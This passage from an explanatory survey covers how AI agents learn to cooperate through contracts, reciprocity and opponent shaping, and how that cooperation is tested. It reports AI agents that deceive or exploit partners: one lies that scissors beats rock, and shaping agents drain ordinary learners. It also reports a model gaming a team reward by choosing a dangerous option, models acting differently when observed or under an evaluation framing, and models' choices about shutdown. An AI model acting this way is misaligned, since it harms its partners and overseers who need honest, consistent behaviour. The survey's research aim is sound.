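Agents that learn by trial and error may not find these equilibria. An agent can't judge a contract until it has learned how everyone behaves under it, and it won't learn that if it settles too early on a few contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. For the first nine tenths of training, the program imposed random contracts, so the agents learned how to act under each one and what it was worth to them. The researchers then froze that behaviour and trained the agents only to propose, accept and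 reject contracts.

They tested this on groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, including the river and orchard. To keep learning manageable, each game's contracts had a single adjustable number. In the river game, it was the fee the other agents paid for each piece of waste an agent removed. In the orchard game, it was a charge for picking apples where few were left. In a traffic game, an ambulance could pay the cars ahead of it to let it through.

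With contracts, agents reached the highest possible total reward in the prisoner's dilemma. In the river, orchard and traffic games, the two-stage method matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in the two-agent orchard game, where the agents had so much space that they hardly competed. Agents that trained separately, or could only send gifts, generally did much worse. Ordinary training with contracts was enough in the simpler games but did less well in the larger ones.

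The researchers had to know where the conflict lay before they could design each contract. In the orchard, a contract that charged for every apple, or for moving around, would not have helped. They propose future work on learning which features a contract should depend on. They also measured success by total reward, which doesn't show whether each agent gained.

### When nobody can see who defected

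The depot contract works only if someone can tell which agent grabbed. Suppose the meter records only the total power drawn, so an enforcer can see that exactly one agent grabbed but not which one. The contract can then specify only one payment for that case, say *x* from A to B. If A's agent grabbed, A gets 3 − *x*, and if B's agent grabbed, B gets 3 + *x*. To deter both, each amount would have to be below 2, but no payment between the firms can achieve this, because *x* would have to be both above 1 and below −1.

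The firms could still bring in an outsider by each agreeing to pay the depot's owner 1.5 whenever the meter showed that one agent had grabbed alone. That agent would then get 1.5 instead of 2. But the innocent firm would also have to pay, and the owner would have a reason to hope for defection.

Paying for results has a similar problem. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) gives the example of a father who asks two children to set up a Christmas tree and can see only the result. The tree stands if both help, half the time if one helps, and never if neither does. Suppose helping costs each child 1, and the father pays each child *w* if the tree stands. Helping raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points whatever the other child does, so it is worthwhile only if *w* is above 2. If the father could see who helped, he would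 need to pay each child only slightly more than 1.

Thoma and colleagues trained a neural network to write such contracts for randomly generated games with up to 16 actions for each of two agents. A second network predicted how the agents would respond. According to its predictions, the contracts raised the designer's average payoff by 0.25 or 0.33, depending on the definition of equilibrium. When an exact solver computed the responses instead, the gains fell to 0.05 and 0.20. The first network had apparently learned to exploit the second's mistakes, so designers should check learned incentives against something other than the model used to train them. These contracts also maximise the designer's gain rather than the agents'.

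*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) takes a more theoretical approach. The designer first experiments to find which payments change an agent's behaviour, then uses those payments to steer it. Under certain assumptions about how the agent learns and explores, the average shortfall from the best possible total shrinks towards zero over time.

Language models might not need such precise incentives if they were willing to help even when it reduced their own reward. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a task in which an agent could either answer a question for a reward of 0.35 or give up *k* to look up a hidden danger that threatened another agent. Looking it up earned the team a total reward of 1, of which the agent received a share *α*. The agent therefore gained by helping if *α* was above 0.35 + *k*. With *k* = 0.1,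 an agent with a 50 per cent share gained by helping and one with a 40 per cent share lost, although the team gained 0.55 in both cases.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this threshold almost exactly. It never helped when its share was just too small and always helped when its share was just large enough. Claude Opus 4.8 switched close to the same point but still helped in 46 per cent of all cases where its share was too small, and Claude Fable 5 helped in 98 per cent of them. The models had understood the payoffs, so they seem to have differed in what they were willing to do. A platform that can't choose which models its users bring should assume that some will help only if their share is large enough.

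Malenfant also found that rewarding the team's success can encourage the wrong behaviour. An automatic method for improving prompts raised the success of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, from 22 to 100 per cent, but the share of cases in which the model looked up the danger fell from 51 per cent to almost none. The model had learned that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant changed that pattern, success dropped to 12.5 per cent, and reversing the pattern reduced it to zero. A second method, which rewarded agents for how much their look-ups contributed, kept them looking up the danger.

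Measurement errors do less harm to the depot contract than to a grim trigger. If the meter misreads each agent's action 10 per cent of the time, the contract still works as long as *t* is above 1.25 instead of 1, because mistaken payments cancel out on average. Under a grim trigger, one mistake can end cooperation for good. Even if the meter misreads each agent's action only 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake within 50 nights is 63 per cent.

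### Who writes the contract

Under Christoffersen and colleagues' rules, the proposer can take the whole gain, and learning agents do move toward that outcome. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studied an adviser that could see an entire grid and a collector that could see only part of it. The adviser offered advice in return for a share of the collector's reward, and the collector could accept or refuse. The table shows the results when both agents wanted the collector to gather apples.

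| Collector's view of the grid | Collector alone | Free advice: collector, adviser | Paid advice: collector, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | −20.8 | 53.7, 53.7 | 6.3, 78.5 |
| About 50% | 11.7 | 53.7, 53.7 | 20.1, 81.0 |

Both agents did better with paid advice than when the collector worked alone, so the contract passes a fallback test in which the fallback is no advice. But compared with free advice, the collector lost most of its reward and the total reward fell. The adviser already had good reason to help without payment, and the contract mainly let it charge for that help. The collector that could see more kept more of its reward because it had a better alternative to signing.

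Limiting the size of payments would restrain the proposer, though Christoffersen and colleagues warn that it may also rule out some useful contracts. Another option is CoopEval's vote, in which every player can propose a draft and approve the ones it likes. At the depot, the firms could set the signing payment with one of the bargaining rules discussed earlier. The Nash rule would set it at zero and leave each firm with 2. None of these methods protects people outside the contract, such as customers who would be harmed if the firms agreed to fix prices.

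### Who enforces it

In most of these experiments, contracts are enforced automatically. Christoffersen and colleagues' agents can't break one because the program adjusts their rewards, and Sreenivas and Larson assume enforcement in their model. Real enforcement is less certain. If a court or platform collects the depot payment *t* with probability *c*, the expected penalty is *ct*, so *t* must exceed 1/*c*. A payment of 1.5 is enough only if the enforcer collects it more than two thirds of the time.

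Enforcement also requires someone to decide what the agreement covers. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate their own terms in a board game. Every square except the start and the goal is red or blue, and a player gives up a chip of the matching colour to enter it. One player starts with all the red chips and the other with all the blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each chip left over earns 5.

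In one version, players could promise chips for each other's later moves and then break the promise. The contracts made these promises binding. For one type, a judge model turned the agreement into code that moved the chips automatically, and a player who couldn't supply a promised chip scored zero. For another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation at each turn to decide whether it covered the move. Code leaves less room for dispute, but ordinary language can cover more situations if the judge understands it as the players did.

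Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve cooperation beyond what trading alone achieved. The models struggled on boards where one player could finish without help. Such a player ends with 70 points if it takes a shortest route alone. If its partner needs one of its chips to reach the goal, an even swap leaves the stronger player at 70, so it has no reason to trade. If the partner gives two chips for one, the stronger player ends with 75 points and the partner gets 65 instead of zero. A third type of contract let players transfer points after reaching the goal, so the weaker player could give the stronger one some of its points in return for help.

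Some agents will meet where no court, platform or trusted mediator can enforce a deal. AI agents are also easy to create and shut down, so a firm that cheats may be able to return under a new name and escape its bad reputation. Cooperation then has to rest on repeated dealings with partners the agent can recognise, where the outcome depends on how the agent responds when a partner takes more than its share.

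## Training systems to reciprocate and resist exploitation

An agent that reciprocates can cooperate without being easy to exploit. It spreads when its partner spreads and grabs when its partner grabs. At the depot, a programmer can write that rule in one line. In a long negotiation, nobody can list every cooperative move in advance, so the agent has to learn to reciprocate. Own-score training rarely teaches this, because each learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed. Opponent shaping instead trains the agent to account for what its partner will learn from its actions.

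### Looking one learning step ahead

Suppose B's agent spreads with probability *q* each night. A's agent spreads with probability *m* on the night after B's agent spread, and never on the night after it grabbed. A's agent then spreads on a fraction *mq* of nights, so on average

A's payoff = 1 − *mq* + 2*q*

and B's payoff is 1 − *q* + 2*mq*. If *m* is 0, A's agent always grabs, and if *m* is 1, it plays tit-for-tat. B's agent gains by spreading more often only if *m* is above 1/2, so A's agent could teach it to spread by responding more reliably. An own-score learner won't discover this. While *q* stays fixed, raising *m* only costs A money.

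Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that takes the teaching effect into account. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take one own-score learning step, and it adjusts its behaviour to improve its own payoff after that step. If *V*A and *V*B are the two average payoffs and *η* is the size of the partner's step, the agent moves *m* in the direction of

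∂*V*A/∂*m* + *η* × (∂*V*A/∂*q*) × (∂²*V*B/∂*m*∂*q*).

The term before the plus sign is ordinary own-score learning. In the term after it, ∂*V*A/∂*q* is how much A gains when B's agent spreads more, and the second derivative is how much a change in *m* alters B's reason to spread. In this example the expression is −*q* + 2*η*(2 − *m*). If *q* and *m* are both 0.5 and *η* is 0.2, it equals −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, so A's agent becomes more responsive, and B's agent then starts learning to spread. Shaping requires repeated games, because in a single night's game nothing A's agent does can change what B's agent gains by grabbing, so the second derivative is zero.

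Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma that has the depot's payoffs with 3 subtracted from each. Adding the 3 back gives these averages:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two own-score learners | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Own-score learner, LOLA agent | 1.46 | 1.72 |
| Two LOLA agents | 1.96 | 1.96 |

An agent does better by switching to LOLA, whichever method the other side uses. Pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for pairs of own-score learners.

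LOLA has practical problems, though. The agent needs its partner's internal parameters or an estimate of them. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer the partner's parameters from its behaviour. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules out large language models. Finally, LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false whenever the partner uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

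### Replacing the look-ahead with a weight

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to get a similar effect. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent could expect on average in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment changes the weight that training puts on A's action on night *t* to

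*X*ₜ + *βγ* × (sum over earlier nights *k* of *γ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ*X*ₖ) × *Y*ₜ.

Here *X*ₜ is the advantage for A on night *t* and *Y*ₜ is the advantage for B. The sum in brackets measures how well A has been doing, and the discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, gives recent nights the most weight. *β* sets the strength of the added term, so if *β* is 0, only own-score learning remains. The product favours actions that help B when A has been doing well and actions that hurt B when A has been doing badly.

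At the depot, suppose both agents have been choosing at random. Spreading tonight then has an average advantage of −0.5 for A and 1 for B. With *β* = 2 and *γ* = 0.9, and counting only last night's result and immediate payoffs, the weights are:

| Last night | A's advantage last night | Weight on spreading tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Both spread | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| A grabbed, B spread | 1.5 | 1.93 |
| A spread, B grabbed | −1.5 | −2.93 |
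| Both grabbed | −0.5 | −1.31 |

Training therefore pushes A's agent towards tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The derivation assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the more that action is worth to it. A's agent can then influence its partner by changing what the partner's actions are worth. Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's update, under a technical condition, contains the same kind of product of advantages, so their method keeps the mechanism without the computationally demanding derivatives. They also proved that the added term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. This protects good equilibria, but grabbing every night is also an equilibrium, and agents that have settled there get no push to leave.

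### Three objectives in Trust-and-Split

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that training cooperative language models to maximize their own scores makes them opportunistic. They also tested whether Advantage Alignment does better. For this they designed Trust-and-Split, a negotiation game in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds.

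Each player receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors that the other can't see. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both propose at the same time how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Both hands and proposals then become public, so a player can discover a lie and respond to it in the next round.

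The joint gain is largest when the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins. That player gets 100 and the other gets nothing, but each holds the winning hand half the time, so two players who cooperate this way average 50 a round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they take five each, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. A player who always asks for ten while its partner keeps cooperating averages 52.5, which is 2.5 more than it would get by cooperating, and its partner's average falls from 50 to 25.

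Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on three objectives: the model's own score, the sum of both players' rewards, and Advantage Alignment. They did eight training runs for each objective, each with a different random seed.

| Training objective | Average with a copy of itself | Average against an own-score agent | What the own-score agent gets |
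|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on their own score told the truth about their hands but asked for every coin. Agents trained on the sum of the scores did almost perfectly with each other, but ended up 10 below the fallback against a greedy partner. The Advantage Alignment agents lost only 1.3 to the same partner because they retaliated. In one game, an agent answered a greedy proposal with a greedy one of its own, then went back to sharing once its partner did.

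On these figures, a firm does better with the sum-trained agent until almost half of all partners are greedy. But greedy partners would probably become more common, because a greedy, own-score agent scores 50.6 against a sum-trained agent, slightly more than another sum-trained agent would. Against an Advantage Alignment agent it scores 30.0, well below the 41.6 that another reciprocating agent gets.

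The results were similar in a game where players divide hats, books and balls whose values both can see. Advantage Alignment agents reached about 86 per cent of the best possible total when they played each other. Against a player who always asked for everything, they scored 82.0 and the greedy player scored 86.5. An agent that always cooperated scored 68.3 against the greedy player's 141.7. Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either negotiation game.

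A harder test is to train an adversary, as recommended in the section on checks before deployment. Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting, and trained a Qwen agent to maximise its own score against it in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to win. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, so that it seemed to hold the winning hand. GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning on arithmetic, accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. GPT-5 nano also accepted the claim, in a single run. When the researchers froze an Advantage Alignment agent instead, the adversary couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned the highest score.

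The training is less reliable than the averages suggest. In Trust-and-Split, 2 of the 8 seeds produced greedy agents. If those two earned the fallback, the other six averaged about 46, so a developer has to check each trained agent instead of trusting the method. The formula was also not enough by itself. Half the time, agents practised against earlier versions of themselves, and without this the agents in the hats-and-books game became greedy. In Trust-and-Split, learning stalled unless the researchers compared games that had been dealt the same hands. Setting *β* too high made agents deliberately do badly, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive weight.

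Piche and colleagues used the same prompt and settings to train Olmo 3 7B, an open model from another family. All three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps, and the model produced malformed text. The researchers hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo, so better settings might fix this.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

A less friendly strategy can also lead to reciprocity. Suppose A's agent sets *m* to 0.6. B's payoff is then 1 + 0.2*q*, so B's agent does best by spreading every night, which gives B 1.2 and A 2.4. However often B's agent spreads, A's gain over the fallback is seven times B's. This is *extortion*, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best response while the extorter keeps most of the gain. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that such strategies exist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

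If B's agent adopts the same extortionate strategy, each agent spreads less often than the other did, and both end up grabbing. If A's agent then switches to spreading every night, B's agent will spread on 60 per cent of nights, and A will get 1.2 instead of 1. B has the same incentive to switch, so two extortionists push each other towards cooperation.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in learning agents. Agents that could observe a partner's learning learned to extort own-score learners, but when two of these extortionists trained against each other, they became cooperative. A group made up only of agents that could observe learning never escaped mutual defection. A group that also contained own-score learners did, because those learners gave the others a reason to stop defecting. Meetings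 between extortionists then made their demands fairer.

This also explains why LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few learning steps ahead but do badly when they look many steps ahead (up to 20 in the experiments). Over a long look-ahead, the imagined partner becomes less like the real one and easy to exploit, so both agents try to extort each other.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that separate own-score learners are unnecessary because one agent can play both roles. A network that remembers the game so far can adapt to its partner within a single game without changing its parameters, which researchers call *in-context learning*. An agent that adapts within each game is in effect a fast learner compared with a partner that trains over thousands of games, which makes it a target for shaping.

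They trained small recurrent networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, defined by its chance of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The networks were not told which kind of opponent they faced. Both learning algorithms they tried led to stable cooperation between learners.

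To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages. A network trained only against the fixed strategies learned to work out which one it was facing and settle on the best response within the game. When they froze that network and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to extort it. When two extortionists trained together, each got the other to cooperate more during a game, and training then reinforced the change. With the more standard of the two algorithms, some of these pairs later went back to defecting.

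Two further experiments removed parts of the set-up, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, the network was given its partner's fixed strategy, or the fact that the partner was another learner, at the start of each game, so it no longer had to infer this from the partner's moves. The other removed the partners with fixed strategies, so the network had no variety of partners to adapt to. Without adaptation during the game, neither agent could shape the other's behaviour.

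Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate this way with ordinary methods, because they already adapt in context and train on varied behaviour. Piche and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. Every model family they trained on its own score became greedy, despite being able to adapt in context. Adding earlier versions of the agent as partners didn't help without the Advantage Alignment term. But those versions are much less varied than random strategies, so nobody has yet fairly tested the idea on language models.

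### When shaping exploits the partner

An agent that can teach its partner to cooperate may also be able to teach it to accept a bad deal. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, demonstrated this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B. One learned from its own score and updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five episodes and was given a running count of past outcomes, so its reward depended on how its partner changed between updates. The shaper had no information about its partner's parameters or learning method.

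| Game | Two own-score learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper prefers mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The prisoner's dilemma result is worse for the partner than extortion. An extorted partner that learns well still gets at least its fallback, but this partner got 0.10 when it could have had 1 by defecting. The shaper cooperated enough to keep its partner cooperating, then slowly stopped. The partner presumably learned too slowly to notice.

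In the stag hunt, the same method tripled both agents' payoffs. It also produced mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma once the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for that outcome. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs didn't work, because it made the shaper cooperate while its partner defected. The technique steers a partner toward whatever behavior the shaper's reward favors. The same is true of methods that influence a partner's beliefs. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), the reward determines whether the agent encourages cooperation, hides its intentions or confuses the other side.

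The same agent can cooperate with copies of itself and exploit other learners. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to find a learning rule instead of deriving one by hand. The resulting agent needs no access to its partner's rewards or parameters once deployed. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, it cooperated with copies of itself in 93.4 per cent of rounds. Against an own-score learner, it eventually cooperated in only 16.4 per cent of rounds, while its partner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. The agent averaged 3.96 points per round and its partner 0.90. A firm that tested the agent only against copies of itself would see it cooperate in most rounds and miss this exploitation.

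The argument for training agents to reciprocate is that reciprocity protects cooperators. Extortion works on partners that adapt but fails against partners that reciprocate exactly. If B's agent plays tit-for-tat, an *m* of 0.6 leads both agents to grab and A gets 1, whereas an *m* of 1 would give it 2. An agent trained to reciprocate therefore protects its owner and removes the reward for extortion. Exploiters also do badly against each other. In Lee and colleagues' Chicken tournament, two methods had trained only against own-score learners. When they played each other, neither gave way, and they averaged 0.06 and 0.26 a round. If both had swerved, each would have got 3.

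Shaped partners don't always lose, either. In a two-player version of the river game, Meulemans and colleagues' agents taught own-score learners to do more than their share of the cleaning. Those learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by other methods, because the river was cleaner and the agents attacked each other less. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues' reciprocators took some advantage of generous partners, scoring 44.9 to the partners' 37.1, but both sides scored well above the fallback of 27.5.

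The case for reciprocity seems stronger than the case against it, because without it cooperative agents would be exposed to anyone willing to train an exploiter. But that doesn't justify releasing every agent that can shape its partners. Agents that practise only on weak learners tend to become exploiters, so a developer should include capable partners in training and then measure how weak ones fare. A firm whose agent might be exploited can stop it from retraining on its dealings with strangers. That helps only partly, since Weis and colleagues' extortionists exploited a network whose parameters were frozen but which still adapted within each game.

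### Two players and small games

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two-player games. Garcia Segura and colleagues used a single model with two billion parameters, whose moves were each one word. Weis and colleagues used far smaller networks. The main exception to the two-player format is a seven-player version of the orchard game, in which Duque and colleagues had five copies of a trained agent play with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an exploitative one scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the next best method 0.94, although the researchers had picked the best of ten training runs.

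In groups larger than two, retaliation can also hurt agents that did nothing wrong. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the Advantage Alignment formula for any number of agents. The formula multiplies every other agent's advantage by the same record of how well things have gone for the learner. This record doesn't identify which agent caused a loss. If a third firm's agent grabs the peak at the depot, A's record worsens, and the formula then favours actions that hurt B as well as the third firm's agent.

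Advantage Alignment also requires the partner's advantages, and therefore its rewards, during training, though not afterwards. These are easy to get when a developer trains an agent against copies of that agent in a simulation the developer wrote. Two competing delivery firms would have to share their real payoffs or guess each other's, and an agent trained on a wrong guess might reward conduct that its partner doesn't value.

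There is also little independent confirmation. The original Advantage Alignment paper and the language-model version share several researchers. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method and tried to reproduce its prisoner's dilemma result with small networks, all six runs failed. No code was available for that experiment, so their reconstruction may be at fault. Lee and colleagues' own learned rule has a similar weakness outside the simplest games. In the Coin Game, it stopped shaping its partner and behaved like an ordinary learner that pursues only its own score.

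## Testing why systems cooperate and with whom

Lee and colleagues' agent cooperated with copies of itself in 93 per cent of rounds but exploited an ordinary learner. A high joint score with copies or training partners is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will treat anyone else. The table compares three depot agents by their long-run average payoffs, with the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

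| Agent | With a copy of itself | With tit-for-tat | With a partner that always grabs | With a partner that always spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always spreads | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Spreads only with copies | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

All three agents do equally well with copies of themselves. But any exploiter can take advantage of the agent that always spreads, and the agent in the bottom row cooperates only with its copies.

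Agents that train together can also learn each other's habits. Suppose the depot has one fast charger with an early and a late slot. In training, A's agent learned to take the early slot and B's agent the late one, so they never clash. If two firms then buy A's agent, both copies go for the early slot every night, because neither has learned to check which slot is free.

Language models can have similar trouble coordinating with copies of themselves. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tend to do well when they need to make the same choice, as in a stag hunt. They are more likely to fail when they need to take different roles, because both reason their way to the same role.

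Mixed teams of language models may avoid the collapse in performance that older learning agents suffered with strangers. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested models on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one or more o4-minis scored in between. But Hanabi players all want the same result, so the game doesn't test whether a model would exploit a stranger.

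### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 80 tests built around unfamiliar partners. The paper gives the example of a manufacturer of self-driving cars, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Melting Pot therefore tests agents in both positions. Agents may practise in each environment beforehand, but not with the partners used in the test. In another kind of test, copies of a single agent fill every role, which would expose the problem with the two early chargers.

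The tests revealed weaknesses that did not show in training scores. In a stag hunt, two of the learning methods scored about the same with training partners whether agents shared their rewards or kept their own. With unfamiliar partners, the agents that had shared rewards scored closer to random play than those that had kept their own. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In the river game, however, only agents trained on shared rewards did significantly better than random.

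A later contest used Melting Pot to compare 23 teams on 51 unseen scenarios. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, found that the top entries were more likely to score well where the task didn't require cooperation. The winner used hard-coded strategies for particular environments, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at cooperating. Pairing agents with unfamiliar partners is therefore not enough to test cooperation if an agent can earn a high score without dealing with them.

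The Concordia contest, held in 2024, applied the same approach to language models. Entrants wrote the software around a model, such as its memory and the way it processed observations. Everyone had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, so that a larger budget couldn't buy a better one. The agents then took part in five kinds of situation, all conducted in text:

- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over prices
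- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants playing social dilemmas on a reality show

Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers tested the agents on 14 hidden ones with different places, times and partners. Most partners were open to cooperation, but the organisers included some that were not, to check whether agents could protect themselves.

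*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score of 0.426 for the 25 teams, where 0 is the lowest possible result and 1 is the highest. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered expected scores by 10 to 20 percentage points.

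The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports that 15 entries beat the best of the organisers' own agents, but Smith and colleagues' later statistical analysis found only five that did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests they had tuned their agents to the public ones. Gemma 2 9B is now far behind current models, so the contest is more useful as a test design than as a measure of what AI can do. The Cooperative AI Foundation does not appear to have held a second round, although Google DeepMind released a new version of the Concordia software in August 2025.

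### Changing the partner, the audience and the stakes

An agent's reasons for cooperating affect what it will do when conditions change. An agent that spreads to protect its reputation may grab when nobody can find out, while one that values the other firm's gains should keep spreading. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed an experiment to tell these motives apart.

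Each model was told that it was running on a platform where it earned credits by completing tasks. Every round cost 10 credits in upkeep, and the platform would permanently shut down any model whose balance fell below zero. The model then chose between two packages of tasks, each setting the pay for both that model and another one.

| What the choice measures | Starting balances: model, other | One package pays: model, other | The alternative pays: model, other |
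|---|---|---|---|
| How much it values the other's credits | 100, 100 | 0, 40 | an adjustable amount, 0 |
| Whether it accepts its own shutdown | 9, 20 | 0, 10,000 | 1, 0 |
| Whether it allows the other's shutdown | 20, 9 | 100, 0 | 0, 1 |

If a model is equally likely to choose 40 credits for the other party or 40 for itself, it values the other party's gain as much as its own. In the other two choices, a model with 9 credits needs one more to survive the round.

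A fourth choice kept everyone's pay at 10 credits and changed only the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to choose data labelling over tutoring. It could keep six labelling tasks and leave the other model with six tutoring tasks, or take on one or two tutoring tasks so that the other model could switch two or four to labelling. Giving away credits might bring some later benefit, but giving away pleasant work is harder to explain as an investment.

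Perrault and Wilder described the other model in seven ways. It could be the model's own "continuation" or a "fork" of it, both with the same weights (the numbers learned in training) and the same conversation history. It could also be another instance of the model with a different history, or a different model. Some descriptions of a different model added that it had similar goals, had similar capabilities, or spent most of its spare resources on video games.

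They also varied the audience. In the baseline, the other model would never learn of the choice, while in the public version, future partners would see it. In a third version, the prompt described a simulated evaluation used in training, which rewarded each model for its own credits averaged over many runs.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits equally whether they went to a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, and valued other partners' credits less. It often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for any other partner, including a fork. When its choices were public, it gave more weight to other models' credits and gave up more of its preferred tasks, but it was no more willing to accept its own shutdown and no less willing to allow the other model's.

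GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, behaved similarly. It put some value on keeping any partner running, at about the same rate in public and in private. It also gave less similar models more credits and preferred tasks when future partners would find out. Both models became less cooperative in the version that described an evaluation.

Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone and valued other models' credits as much as its own. It accepted its own shutdown to benefit others, refused to let others shut down, and almost always gave up work it preferred. The main exception was the video-game player, which it was more willing to let shut down. Publicity made little difference. In the evaluation version, it favoured credits for its own continuation or fork over credits for other models. Neither of the other two models did this in the same way.

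A platform that publishes agents' records might therefore get more cooperation from GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 but little more from Claude Fable 5.1. If a firm uses Fable, its partners may learn that they can exploit the model without losing its help.

### What the choices reveal about motives

The method is to change a factor that is relevant to one motive but not to another. Publicity changes the value of a good reputation without changing the partner, so GPT-5.6 Sol's response to it is evidence that reputation matters to the model. The descriptions of the continuation and the fork differ by one word, so helping either should be equally useful. Since GPT-5.6 Sol treated them differently, usefulness can't be the whole explanation, and Perrault and Wilder conclude that the model values some partners' gains for their own sake.

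The reverse inferences are weaker. If the model had treated a continuation and a fork alike, it might have cared about both equally or about neither. Extra help for a partner with similar goals is also ambiguous, because the model might value that partner or might expect the partner to spend its credits on something they both want.

Even the stronger inferences have alternative explanations. A model that regards a continuation as itself could accept shutdown out of self-interest, much as a person might give up money today to have more tomorrow. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that it is unclear where an AI agent's self ends. Fable's indifference to publicity makes concern for its reputation unlikely, but it doesn't establish concern for others, because training may have taught Fable to give generous answers whoever is watching. One of Fable's results rests on only five answers, because Fable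 refused 43 of 48 requests to choose.

The credits were fictional too. Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter how current models behave, and they offer the experiment mainly as a method for testing future models with more stable dispositions.

Reading a model's stated reasons only partly shows why it cooperates. GLM 5.3's full reasoning was available, and most of its changes in behaviour came in responses that mentioned the relevant reason, such as reputation. But it gave fewer preferred tasks to the video-game player without clearly explaining why. OpenAI provides only summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, and several of that model's changes in behaviour were almost undetectable in them.

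### When models notice the test

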